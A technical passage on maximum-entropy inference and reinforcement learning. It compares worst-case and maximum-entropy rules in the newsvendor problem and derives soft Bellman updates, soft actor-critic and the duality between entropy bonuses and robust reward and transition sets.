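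Jaynes conceded that the entropy of a continuous quantity requires a reference measure, which describes how densely the possibilities lie along the scale, and that the conclusions depend on this measure. Grünwald and Dawid show that when the reference is itself a probability distribution, maximising entropy means choosing the belief with the smallest KL divergence from it, so someone must supply an initial belief before the rule can be applied.

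Jaynes's remedy was to look for changes that leave the problem the same. Suppose two people whose clocks run at different speeds estimate the rate of some event, and neither knows the time scale. Their states of knowledge are the same, so their beliefs should have the same form, and the only density that satisfies this is proportional to 1/rate. The method works when a person's ignorance has enough symmetry, but knowing only that a survival probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9 provides no obvious symmetry of this kind.

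Other methods of inference face the same difficulty. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* proves that if a method is unaffected by irrelevant information and by how the problem is described, it yields essentially no conclusions beyond those that follow logically from the premises. This helps explain why the worst-case value passes the test, since a lower bound over a set follows logically from the set. Anyone who wants a single probability for each model has to accept some dependence on the description. Halpern and Koller suggest requiring only that the answer stay the same under a restricted class of changes to the description.

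### Ordering stock with a known mean and standard deviation

Stock ordering lets us compare the two rules directly. A retailer must choose an order before seeing demand, and knows only that demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The critical ratio is the profit lost on each unit of unmet demand, divided by the sum of that profit and the loss on each unsold unit. If the retailer knew the distribution of demand, the best order would be the quantity that demand stays below with a probability equal to this ratio.

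The maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean and standard deviation is the normal distribution. Demand cannot be negative, but with these numbers this constraint hardly changes the result. At a critical ratio of 0.8, the retailer orders 100 + 30 × 0.842, or 125.2.

Herbert Scarf worked out the worst-case order in 1958. For critical ratio c, it is

mean + (standard deviation/2) × (2c − 1)/√(c(1 − c)),

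which gives 122.5 at a ratio of 0.8. The worst-case distribution behind this order has only two possible levels of demand, 85 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2, and the order lies halfway between them. At a ratio of 0.95 the two levels are about 93 and 231, and the worst-case order rises to 161.9, well above the maximum-entropy order of 149.3. Caution here means holding more stock, because the costly surprise is a rare surge in demand.

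The table compares the profits, in units where each unit sold instead of salvaged adds 1.

| Critical ratio | Rule | Order | Expected profit if demand is normal | Lowest possible expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Worst case | 122.5 | 71.57 | 68.00 |
| 0.8 | Maximum entropy | 125.2 | 71.60 | 67.97 |
| 0.95 | Worst case | 161.9 | 91.69 | 88.46 |
| 0.95 | Maximum entropy | 149.3 | 91.91 | 88.33 |

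Even where the two rules' orders differ by more than 12 units, each rule's profit is at most about 0.25% lower than the other's when judged by the other's measure. The choice of rule matters more when demand is more variable or the margin is thin.

Andersson, Jörnsten and colleagues (2013) tested such cases in *A maximum entropy approach to the newsvendor problem with partial information*. They drew 100,000 demand distributions for each of three critical ratios. Each distribution had ten demand levels, drawn uniformly between 0 and 300, with random probabilities. They gave each rule the true mean and standard deviation and measured how much expected profit it lost compared with a retailer who knew the whole distribution. They also tested the order that minimises the largest regret, in Savage's sense.

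| Critical ratio | Average profit with full knowledge | Average loss, worst case | Average loss, minimax regret | Average loss, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 66.17 | 1.14 | 2.13 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 28.23 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 6.13 | 2.55 | 1.90 | 0.51 |

The maximum-entropy rule also had smaller losses in bad cases, which surprised the researchers. At a critical ratio of 0.8, its 99th-percentile loss was 2.03, compared with 4.37 for the worst-case rule. At a ratio of 0.2, the losses were 2.19 and 8.44.

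Part of the gap at low critical ratios arises because Scarf's rule orders nothing when no positive order can guarantee a non-negative expected profit. When Andersson and colleagues kept only distributions with a standard deviation of at least half the mean, this condition always held at a ratio of 0.2, so the worst-case rule missed the entire available profit, which averaged 5.54.

They also tried a more realistic version, in which the retailer estimates the mean and standard deviation from ten demand observations. Over 1,000 repetitions with one demand distribution, average expected profit was 76.61 under maximum entropy, 73.79 under minimax regret and 53.18 under the worst-case rule.

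#### Did the random draws favour one rule?

Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no neutral way to draw demand distributions, and that their results depend critically on the choice. They tried to avoid an obvious bias, but their draws almost never came close to the distributions the worst-case rule guards against.

Their own analysis suggests that if one scores rules by average result, the best rule orders as if demand followed the average of all the distributions with the given mean and standard deviation. When each distribution has ten demand levels scattered evenly over a range, that average is smooth and spread out, much like a maximum-entropy distribution. The test therefore favours the maximum-entropy rule, although nobody intended this.

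Lumpier demand can reverse the ranking. Suppose demand is about 207 with 7% probability and about 92 otherwise, which keeps the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 30. At a critical ratio of 0.95, the worst-case order earns 0.29 more than the maximum-entropy order under this demand, but 0.22 less under normal demand.

Andersson and colleagues also tested mixtures of two normal distributions, one for ordinary days and one for special events. Maximum entropy did better at nearly every critical ratio, but these mixtures are also smooth. When the researchers instead tested both rules on the distribution that is worst for the maximum-entropy order, the worst-case rule did better, as it must, by a moderate amount at most of the critical ratios.

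Perakis and Roels (2008), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, found that maximum-entropy distributions perform well when judged by the largest regret over all distributions that fit the retailer's information. This evidence does not depend on random draws. Together, the results make maximum entropy a good default for a retailer with no particular reason to expect rare jumps in demand. A retailer who could not survive such a jump still has a reason to prefer the worst-case order.

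### The soft Bellman update

Applying Jaynes's rule to a whole MDP would require a belief over complete models and an average over all of them. The soft value avoids this by using only the nominal model.

Consider a single state, and let Q(a) be the value of taking action a there. The learner chooses action probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a).

The solution follows the same steps as for the opponent who pays a KL penalty. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) equals the same constant μ:

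Q(a) − τ log π(a) − τ = μ.

Solving for π gives

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(a)/τ).

It follows that τ log π(a) equals Q(a) − τ log Z. Putting this back into the objective cancels every Q(a) and leaves the soft value of the state:

V = τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ).

Researchers call this function log-sum-exp. With n actions, it lies between the highest Q(a) and that value plus τ log n, so it approaches the ordinary maximum as τ falls to zero. The opponent's formula has the opposite signs because the opponent shifts probability towards bad next states, while the learner shifts it towards good actions.

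For repeated choice, the soft Bellman update uses this value for the next state:

Q(s,a) ← Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) ( r(s,a,s′) + γτ log Σ_b exp(Q(s′,b)/τ) ).

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) proves that each full round of a slightly more general update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in the ordinary case. A learner without a model can apply the update to one observed transition at a time, and its estimates still converge if it keeps trying every action in every state.

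Fox and colleagues penalise the learner for departing from a prior policy ρ, measuring the departure by KL divergence. The optimal policy is then proportional to ρ(a)exp(Q(a)/τ). If ρ is uniform over n actions, this objective differs from the one with an entropy bonus only by τ log n at each step. A non-uniform ρ can express soft knowledge, for example that moving into a wall is usually but not always a mistake. They advise choosing the highest-entropy prior policy that fits what one knows, which is Jaynes's rule applied to actions.

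The old objection that maximum-entropy probabilities depend on how the possibilities are listed applies to actions too. If two actions are equally good, the entropy bonus gives each a probability of one half. If the designer lists one of them twice under different names, its total probability rises to two thirds. A prior policy that splits a probability of one half between the two copies removes the effect, but the designer has to notice the duplication first.

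### From Ziebart to soft actor-critic

By the 1990s, learning programs already explored by choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), a method known as softmax or Boltzmann exploration. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived a similar exponential rule from Jaynes's principle, but used it for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring someone's rewards from their actions. They studied taxi drivers' routes. Many reward functions can explain the same routes, so they chose the most spread-out distribution over routes that matched the drivers' average use of different kinds of road. Under this distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Ziebart later extended the method to settings where chance affects what happens next. The soft Bellman update computes the solution in those settings.

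Other researchers used the soft update to control a learner. This changes the purpose of the randomness, because a spread-out distribution sensibly describes drivers whose reasons we cannot see, but a learner has access to its own estimates. People do often choose at random in proportion to the reward each option gives. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always did this, while rats almost always chose the better option. Such findings don't show that a learner should choose this way.

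Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, made the approach practical for robots and other systems with continuous actions. It trains two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates Q, and the actor is the policy. The algorithm stores past transitions and reuses them many times. For each stored transition it draws a fresh action a′ from the current policy in the next state and moves the critic's estimate towards

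r + γ( Q(s′,a′) − τ log π(a′|s′) ).

The average of the bracketed term over a′ is the soft value of the current policy, so the algorithm never has to sum over all possible actions. It then adjusts the actor to reduce the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution proportional to exp(Q/τ).

SAC, a widely used maximum-entropy method, normally trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because errors in a single critic tend to push values up. Taking the lower estimate adds a small worst-case element to the method. A later version of SAC adjusts the temperature during training to keep the policy's average entropy near a preset target.

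### Reasons for adding the entropy bonus

One reason to use maximum-entropy value estimates is that the resulting soft policy keeps several good routes in use. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left to a route worth 1.00, or right to a room with four onward routes, each worth 0.95. An ordinary learner always turns left. With τ = 0.1, the room has a soft value of 0.95 + 0.1 log 4, or 1.09, and the soft policy turns right 71% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.96, which is 0.04 less than the ordinary learner's. If the left route closes without warning, the soft policy still earns 0.67 on average, while the ordinary policy earns nothing. However, if one of the four routes on the right closes instead, the soft policy's expected reward drops to 0.80, while the ordinary policy still earns 1.00. The benefit depends on which part of the model is wrong, and in some problems favoring states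 with many options leads to a bad policy.

Exploration is a second motive, because a soft policy gives every action some probability, so the learner keeps collecting evidence about actions that currently look inferior. Eysenbach and Levine point out that ordinary methods can learn random policies without an entropy term. They add that many papers train a random policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it, which suggests that the random policy was not the goal.

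A better argument applies when the learner does not know which outcome will count as success. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2, and the learner opens one jar per attempt until it finds the cookie. If it always opens the left jar, it may never succeed. If it follows a fixed random policy, it minimises the expected number of attempts by opening each jar with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the jar holds the cookie. It then opens the left jar two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. This is the entropy-regularised policy for rewards equal to half the logarithm of each chance, with τ = 1. The result assumes that the learner has no memory between attempts. A learner that remembers which jar it has opened needs only 1.2 attempts on average and does not need to choose randomly.

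A learner can also need a random policy when it sees only part of the state. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) note in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that if such a learner reacts only to what it currently sees, the best random policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one.

Entropy can also make the optimisation easier. Return to two slot-machine arms with estimated pay of 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, and suppose that training has pushed the policy to a 99% chance of choosing A. Many algorithms adjust a parameter θ that sets the probability π of choosing B through π = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The slope of the objective with respect to θ is then

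π(1 − π)( 0.2 + τ log((1 − π)/π) ).

Without the bonus, the slope is 0.002, so learning nearly stalls at the inferior arm. With τ = 0.1, the slope is 0.0065, more than three times as steep. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which entropy smoothed the objective and reduced the number of local optima, points that no small change can improve. They also trained ten policies on chaotic systems at each of five temperature settings, and found that entropy regularisation was associated with greater robustness to noisy observations. They caution that the reasons are not yet well understood. Eysenbach and Levine raise a more basic doubt, that smoothing does not explain why the solution to a smooth but different problem should be good for the original one. One answer is to lower the temperature towards zero during training, so that the two problems become the same.

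Some researchers instead derive the bonus by treating control as probabilistic inference. They imagine a signal of success whose probability grows exponentially with reward, and ask which actions make success likely. Directly maximising the likelihood of success means maximising log E(exp(return)), which favours gambles. A sure return of 1 scores 1, while an even chance of 0 or 2 scores 1.43. Recovering the soft value requires maximising a particular lower bound on this quantity. Eysenbach and Levine take the need for this bound as a sign that people don't really want to maximise the likelihood of success.

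The soft update is attractive in practice because it needs neither an opponent nor an ambiguity set. It only replaces a maximum with a log-sum-exp, which adds almost no computation. For certain ambiguity sets, the entropy bonus also provably provides some of the protection that a worst-case method computes explicitly.

The designer gives up a link to evidence, because a confidence level and a number of observations determine the radius of an ambiguity set but not the temperature τ. SAC adjusts τ automatically to meet an entropy target, but the designer sets that target in advance, however much data the learner has. Fox and colleagues come closer to such a link by increasing 1/τ in proportion to the number of learning steps. The learner then stays near the prior policy while its estimates are noisy and commits to the best action later, which also reduces the error from picking the highest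 of several noisy values. The designer must still choose the rate of growth. Fox and colleagues suggest running short trials at several rates and keeping the one whose learned policy performs best, which requires a setting where trial runs are feasible.

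## When an entropy bonus equals protection against a worst case

The temperature τ sets both the weight on the policy's randomness and the size of an ambiguity set for the rewards. The soft value is the worst-case value over that set, so the entropy bonus and the worst-case rule can be the same calculation when only the rewards are uncertain. But a bonus that ignores the rewards can give at best a lower bound when the transitions are uncertain.

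### From an entropy bonus to an opponent

Consider a single state with n actions and rewards r(a). The log-sum-exp formula gives the highest soft value that any policy can reach. For any policy π and any list of numbers x(a), it follows that

Σ π(a)x(a) + τH(π) ≤ τ log Σ exp(x(a)/τ).

The right-hand side is the convex conjugate of −τH(π). In general, the conjugate of a convex function f is the largest value of Σ π(a)x(a) − f(π) over all π, treated as a function of x. Taking the conjugate twice recovers the original function, and this makes it possible to write the entropy itself as a minimum. The two sides above are equal when x(a) is τ log π(a) plus any constant, so

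τH(π) = min over x of [ τ log Σ exp(x(a)/τ) − Σ π(a)x(a) ].

Adding the expected reward to both sides gives

Σ π(a)r(a) + τH(π) = min over x of [ Σ π(a)( r(a) − x(a) ) + τ log Σ exp(x(a)/τ) ].

The left-hand side is the soft value. On the right, an opponent subtracts x(a) from the reward of each action and pays a price for doing so, the log-sum-exp term. If the opponent increases every x(a) by the same amount c, the expected reward falls by c and the price rises by c, so the total stays the same. The opponent can always shift its changes in this way until the price is exactly zero. A hard limit can therefore replace the price:

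soft value = min of Σ π(a)( r(a) − x(a) ) over all x with Σ exp(x(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

The minimum is at x(a) = τ log π(a), so the worst reward for action a is r(a) − τ log π(a).

Eysenbach and Levine prove the result for repeated choice and any policy that gives every action a positive probability. They limit the opponent's changes only on average over the states that the policy visits, so the set of allowed changes depends on the policy. The opponent can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. Limiting the changes in each state separately gives the same minimum over a smaller set that does not depend on the policy. This set is s-rectangular, so the best worst-case policy can be random.

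Hisham Husain and colleagues proved a more general theorem in 2021, which Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, restate and prove in their own notation. It covers any convex penalty on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The best regularised value equals

min over r′ of ( best ordinary value under r′ + price of changing r to r′ ).

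Here the opponent chooses r′ first, and the learner then solves an ordinary problem with no entropy term. The order does not affect the value because the expected return is linear in the visit frequencies and the opponent's penalty is convex in r′, which allows the maximum and minimum to be exchanged.

### Two arms that pay 2 and 1

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the duality with two slot-machine arms that pay 2 and 1. At τ = 1, the soft policy chooses the first arm with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and the second with probability 0.27. Its expected pay is 1.73 and its entropy is 0.58, so its soft value is 2.31. The opponent changes the first reward to 2 − log 0.73 and the second to 1 − log 0.27. Both equal 2.31, so the learner cannot gain by changing its policy.

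This opponent has raised both rewards. Every allowed change does the same, because the terms exp(x(a)/τ) cannot sum to at most 1 unless each x(a) is zero or negative. A KL penalty for departing from the uniform policy ρ gives a more useful account. Compared with the entropy bonus, it lowers every policy's value by the same constant, τ log n. The opponent's limit becomes

Σ ρ(a) exp(x(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

The opponent now cuts the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, which brings both to 1.62. The table compares three policies under each limit.

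| Chance of choosing the first arm | Expected pay at the original rewards | Worst case, entropy bonus | Worst case, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 2.31 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.19 | 1.50 |

The soft policy is the best worst-case policy in both columns, and the columns differ by log 2 in every row. The KL version behaves more like a maximum because, at any temperature, it lies between the average reward under ρ (here 1.5) and the highest reward, whereas the entropy version exceeds the highest reward.

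In repeated choice, Brekelmans and colleagues show that the opponent facing the optimal policy subtracts Q(s,a) − V(s) from the reward of each action, where V is the soft value with the KL penalty. Actions with Q(s,a) above V(s) lose reward, those below it gain reward, and all of them end up worth V(s). They generally do not end up equal if the policy is not optimal.

This kind of protection does not always require a random policy. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with two actions, worth 1.1 and 0.8, and a different penalty, (τ/2)( Σ π(a)²/ρ(a) − 1 ), at τ = 0.1. The best policy always takes the first action. The opponent can lower that action's reward to 1.05 and raise the other's to 0.95, but the learner still prefers the first. With a KL penalty at the same temperature, the learner would take the second action about 5% of the time.

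### Does the protected set contain the training reward?

Eysenbach and Levine conclude that maximum-entropy learning "is not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". They also find that a higher temperature shrinks the set of reward functions a policy is protected against, a result they call somewhat surprising. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion on both points.

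The constant τ log n accounts for the difference. The training reward corresponds to x(a) = 0 for every action, so each of the n terms is exp(0) = 1. Under the entropy bonus, the terms sum to n, which is above the limit of 1, so the training reward lies outside the set. Under the KL penalty, their average is exactly 1, so the training reward lies on the edge of the set.

A reward function belongs to the protected set only if the policy earns at least the guaranteed value under it. In the bandit example, the policy earns 1.73 at the training rewards. The guaranteed value is 2.31 with the entropy bonus and 1.62 with the KL penalty, so the training rewards belong only to the KL set. Both sides calculated correctly for the same policy, but they used different guaranteed values. A higher temperature raises the guaranteed value under the entropy bonus, which shrinks the protected set, and lowers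 it under the KL penalty, which enlarges the set. Eysenbach and Levine also drew their sets in a second way, requiring each one to contain a given reward function, and found that higher temperatures then protected against more rewards, as in the KL version.

The KL account is the better guide to what a user gains, because a guarantee that holds only when every reward rises is of little use. The protection under the KL account is still narrow, because the average of the reductions x(a), weighted by ρ(a), can never be positive. Some rewards can therefore fall only if others rise. For example, if the first arm's reward drops by 0.1 and the second arm's stays the same, the new rewards are outside the set.

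Giving the opponent an extra budget ε widens the set by allowing every reward to fall by ε. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) find in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this budget lowers the guaranteed value by exactly ε. Since the loss is the same for every policy, only the temperature, and not the budget, affects which policy the learner chooses.

Whether this is a good ambiguity set depends on what the learner is unsure about. Suppose again that one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. A coin toss then guarantees 0.5 and a fixed choice guarantees 0. At τ = 1, the KL set around the best estimates, 0.5 for each arm, includes the two possible reward functions only if the budget is at least 0.12. With a budget of 0.12, the coin toss guarantees only 0.38 and the fixed choice only −0.31, because the set also contains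 many reward functions that the learner could have ruled out.

If instead each arm's reward has a separate interval, the worst-case rule picks the arm with the highest lower limit and does not randomise. No temperature above zero reproduces that behaviour when the estimates are finite.

The same penalty can correspond to more than one set of rewards. Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor, in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, work in the other direction, from a chosen set to a penalty. For the KL penalty, they obtain a set that gives each reward its own minimum, which depends on the policy. In the bandit, that set contains every pair of rewards in which both are at least 1.62. Brekelmans and colleagues' set contains all these pairs and others, such as the original rewards of 2 and 1, yet the worst case is 1.62 in both sets.

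### A lower bound for changed transitions

Changes in the transitions are harder to handle because the return is not linear in them. Eysenbach and Levine obtain a lower bound by turning a change in the transitions into a change in the reward. They consider episodes of T steps with positive rewards, no discounting and τ = 1.

Let P be the nominal transitions and P̃ the opponent's. The argument has four steps:

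1. Write the expected return under P̃ as an average over runs from the nominal model, weighting each run by its probability under P̃ divided by its probability under P.
2. Take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which separates the total reward from the sum of log(P̃/P) over the run.
3. Apply the same inequality to the rewards, replacing the logarithm of the average reward per step with the average of log r.
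4. Treat log(P/P̃) as the opponent's reduction x and apply the reward duality, with pairs of an action and a next state in place of actions.

The outcome is

log(return under P̃) ≥ log T + E( Σₜ [ (1/T) log r + H(next state) + H(π) ] ) − ε,

where the average is under the nominal model. It holds for every P̃ that satisfies

E( Σₜ log Σ P(s′|s,a)/P̃(s′|s,a) ) ≤ ε,

with the inner sum running over all actions a and next states s′. The learner therefore has to train on a pessimistic reward, (1/T) log r plus the entropy of the next state, and not on r itself.

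Eysenbach and Levine state the bound without the final ε, and without it the bound can fail. For example, a policy that chooses once, by coin toss, between two actions that both pay 1 and lead to the same next state earns 1, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus. The formula without ε gives exp(log 2) = 2, which is more than the actual return. The smallest budget ε that admits the nominal model here is log 2, and subtracting it inside the exponent lowers the bound to 1, the correct return. For a fixed ε, the omission doesn't change which policy has the highest bound, but it does affect their point that the set is at least as large as the policy's entropy, because increasing the budget also lowers the bound.

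Computing the pessimistic reward requires a model of the transitions, because it includes the entropy of the next state. If the transitions are equally noisy everywhere, this entropy is constant and the learner can ignore it. The logarithm also makes the bound very loose when any reward is close to zero. Suppose a ten-step episode has one action and no randomness, and the reward is 1 at nine steps and 0.000001 at the tenth. The return is 9, but the bound is only 2.5 even when the opponent changes nothing. The theorem does not apply to tasks that give no reward until the learner reaches a goal.

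Most users train on the reward they care about, but the theorem's bound then applies to a different reward. If the transitions are equally noisy everywhere, training on a reward g gives a bound for the reward exp(Tg). With T = 100, if two actions' training rewards differ by 0.1, their values of exp(Tg) differ by a factor of about 22,000.

The set of transitions is also unusual. If a transition that was possible from a visited state becomes impossible, for example because a door locks, the ratio P/P̃ is infinite and no budget is large enough to include the change. The KL balls in the robust Bellman update can include it. Ruling out a next state that had a probability of 0.1, and scaling up the rest, gives a divergence of only 0.105. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from the usual ones and that maximum-entropy learning may not be robust over the usual sets.

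### Why no fixed bonus can be exact for transitions

A better proof could not turn this bound into an equality. Ashlag and colleagues show this with a short argument about constant rewards.

Let Ω(π,P) be any bonus or penalty that depends on the policy and the nominal transitions but not on the rewards. Policy entropy is one example. Suppose that some set of transition models, which may itself depend on π and P, satisfies

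worst expected return over the set = nominal expected return + Ω(π,P)

for every reward function. Now let every reward equal c. The discounted return is c/(1 − γ) whatever the transitions are, because the learner collects c wherever it goes. The worst return and the nominal return are therefore equal, and Ω(π,P) must be zero. The argument applies to every policy and every nominal model, so Ω is zero everywhere. No nonzero bonus of this kind can reproduce a worst case over transitions.

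When every state gives the same reward, an opponent who controls only the transitions can do no harm. This argument does not apply to reward ambiguity, because an opponent who controls the rewards can make them unequal.

When rewards are equal everywhere, all policies have the same worst-case value over transitions, but a policy that chooses by coin toss still gets a larger entropy bonus than one that makes a fixed choice. Adding a constant to the bonus does not remove this difference. An entropy bonus that happens to match the worst case for one reward function will also stop matching it when the rewards are expressed in different units.

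The theorem rules out an equality that holds for all rewards. It does not rule out lower bounds, or policies that happen to cope well with particular changes, as several do in these researchers' experiments. Ashlag and colleagues also prove that entropy can worsen the average of a policy's worst runs by any amount.

### A penalty that depends on the value function

Derman, Geist and Mannor obtain an exact result for transitions by letting the penalty depend on the value function, which carries information about the rewards. In each state, their opponent can add a perturbation u(s′,a) to the nominal transition probabilities, with a limit η on its size. Measure size by the Euclidean norm ‖·‖, the square root of the sum of squares. The perturbation changes the policy's expected value by

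γ Σ π(a)u(s′,a)V(s′), summed over all a and s′.

This sum is lowest when u points directly against the list of products π(a)V(s′). The norm of that list is ‖π‖ × ‖V‖, so the greatest possible loss is γη‖π‖‖V‖. A similar limit η_r on changes to the rewards in the state adds a loss of η_r‖π‖. The robust Bellman update for a policy is then the ordinary one minus

‖π‖( η_r + γη‖V‖ ).

The update penalises both the policy and the value function, which explains "twice" in the title. ‖π‖ is highest for a policy that always picks the same action and lowest for a uniform policy, so the penalty favours randomness much as entropy does. But the weight on the transition part depends on the size of the values, unlike a fixed τ.

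Limiting only the perturbation's norm also allows perturbed probabilities that do not sum to one. If the perturbation for each action must sum to zero, ‖V − average of V‖ replaces ‖V‖, and the loss depends only on how much the next states' values differ. The table gives the loss under both versions, with η = 0.1 and no discount, for an action that leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0.

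| Values of the two next states | Loss, norm limit only | Loss, probabilities must sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.14 | 0 |

The last column passes the constant-reward test because the penalty is zero when all next states have the same value. The formula is also exact here, since none of the perturbed probabilities is negative. It can overstate the loss when some nominal probabilities are close to zero, because the perturbation it assumes would make them negative.

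The learner can set η from the number of observations, which it cannot do for the temperature. However, it has to compute the norm of the value function at each update. This takes little computation for a table of states but is awkward when there are too many states to list.

### Random actions and varied states

A learner can also receive a bonus for the entropy of the states it visits, and not only for the entropy of its actions. Let d(s) be the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s, and N the number of states. Ashlag and colleagues prove a reward duality for the bonus τH(d):

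worst expected reward over the set = expected reward + τ( H(d) − log N ) − ε.

The set limits how far the policy's average reward in each state may fall. The limit has the same log-sum-exp form as before, but sums over states instead of actions. They derive matching results for policy entropy and for the entropy of state–action pairs, which equals the state entropy plus the average policy entropy. In each case, the opponent lowers the reward for whatever the policy does most often. The table shows how much the opponent reduces the reward when ε = 0, with negative numbers for increases.

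| Entropy bonus on | Reduction in reward | The opponent targets |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in each state | τ log( nπ(a∣s) ) for each action | Likely actions |
| States visited | τ log( Nd(s) ) for each state's average reward | Busy states |
| State–action pairs | τ log( nNd(s)π(a∣s) ) for each pair | Frequent pairs |

Suppose a cleaning robot works in five rooms with two possible actions in each, and τ = 0.1. One policy chooses between the actions with equal probability but spends 60% of its time in the first room and 10% in each of the others. An opponent who targets likely actions cannot lower this policy's average reward, because both actions are equally likely. An opponent who targets the most visited rooms lowers the reward in the first room by 0.11 and raises it in the others by 0.07, which lowers the average reward per step by 0.038. Another policy follows a fixed route that spends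 equal time in every room. The opponent who targets the most visited rooms cannot lower this policy's average reward, but the opponent who targets likely actions lowers it by 0.069 per step.

Policy entropy thus protects against reward changes that target particular actions within a state, while state entropy protects against changes concentrated in particular parts of the environment. At low temperatures, the state-entropy set limits the largest drop in reward in any one state to about ε. At high temperatures, it limits only the average change across states, so the opponent can cut the reward in one state by a large amount if it cuts rewards in the others by less or raises them.

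For changed transitions, state entropy has a lower bound much like Eysenbach and Levine's, again for positive rewards:

worst average reward ≥ exp( E(log r) + τ( H(d) − log N ) − ε ).

Whether a transition model belongs to the set here depends on how much it changes the time spent in each state. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature leaves this set unchanged and can lower the bound but never raise it, because the added term, τ( H(π) − log n ), is never positive. For the robot's fixed route, the bound falls by about 7%. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, and in their experiments policy entropy often helped. They motivate state entropy with blocked paths, but the bound does not cover any change that makes a visited state unreachable, such as a wall built on top of it.

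State entropy is harder to compute as well. The learner can read its action probabilities directly from the policy, but it has to run the policy to estimate how it divides its time between states. With the usual method for states described by D continuous numbers, the error after N runs is proportional to N^(−1/D). When D = 10, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many runs, compared with four times as many for an average return. Estimating entropy from a single run can even favor a policy that is easy to block. In a grid of 2 by 6 squares with one goal, a policy that always follows the longest route gets the highest estimate because it visits the most squares in one run, but a single obstacle on that route would stop it every time.

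### Combining an ambiguity set with an entropy bonus

A learner can use an ambiguity set for the transitions and an entropy term for the policy together. Tien Mai and Patrick Jaillet studied this combination in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021). Each round of updates first takes the worst case over next states and then the soft maximum over actions. With a KL penalty relative to a reference policy ρ, it is

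Q(s,a) ← min over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′)( r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ),

V(s) ← τ log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

As with the ordinary and soft updates, repeated rounds converge from any starting guess.

The earlier gamble has a nominal value of 0.90 and a worst-case value of 0.793 over a KL ball of radius 0.05, while the safe action is worth 0.82. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform ρ, a learner that relies on the nominal model takes the gamble 69% of the time, and one that also accounts for the ambiguity set takes it 43% of the time. This second learner's expected return is at least 0.808 for any transition model in the ball, slightly below the 0.82 it could guarantee by always taking the safe action.

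The reward duality explains why the learner would accept that loss. The combined value, 0.807, is the worst case when one opponent changes both the transitions within the ball and the rewards within the KL set. The learner is still solving a robust MDP, but now both the transitions and the rewards are ambiguous. If its reward estimates are reliable, the entropy term lowers the guaranteed return in exchange for protection the learner does not need.

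The form of the entropy term matters when the value is used as a guarantee. A plain entropy bonus gives the same policy but a value of 0.877, which is more than the policy can guarantee over the ball. The KL penalty never adds to the value, so the result remains a lower bound on the return whenever the true transitions lie in the ball and the rewards are correct.

A designer can also replace the ball with the penalty λD(p‖q). The opponent's minimum then has a closed form, so the learner doesn't need to solve a separate minimisation for every state and action. Each update takes a soft minimum over next states, with weight λ, and then a soft maximum over actions, with weight τ. With λ = 1, the gamble is worth 0.84 and the learner takes it 55% of the time. However, a fixed λ also penalises randomness with known odds.

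## Bias and variance of the two estimates

Robust and soft updates both start from noisy estimates of the rewards and transitions, so the computed values vary from one dataset to the next. The noise also makes the values too high on average whenever the learner keeps the action that looks best. Worst-case estimates lower the values, sometimes too far. Soft values can be too high or too low, depending on which form of the entropy term the learner uses.

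### From noisy data to values that are too high

For a fixed policy, the bias is usually small. Mannor and the same co-authors returned to this subject in 2007, in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, and derived closed-form approximations for both quantities. The approach is to expand the value around the true model. With a single unknown probability p and an estimate p̂, the first terms are

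bias ≈ ½V″(p) × variance of p̂,

standard deviation ≈ V′(p) × standard deviation of p̂.

With γ = 0.9, the machine that earns 1 a day and survives each day with probability p = 0.9 has a value V(p) of 1/(1 − 0.9p), or 5.26. After 100 observations, the estimated survival probability has a standard deviation of 0.03. The value computed from that estimate has a bias of about 0.11 and a standard deviation of about 0.75. The bias depends on the square of the sampling error, so it shrinks faster than the standard deviation as data accumulate.

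Choosing between actions adds a larger bias. Q-learning, the standard method for learning without a model, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action. After each observed transition it moves that estimate a small step towards

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′).

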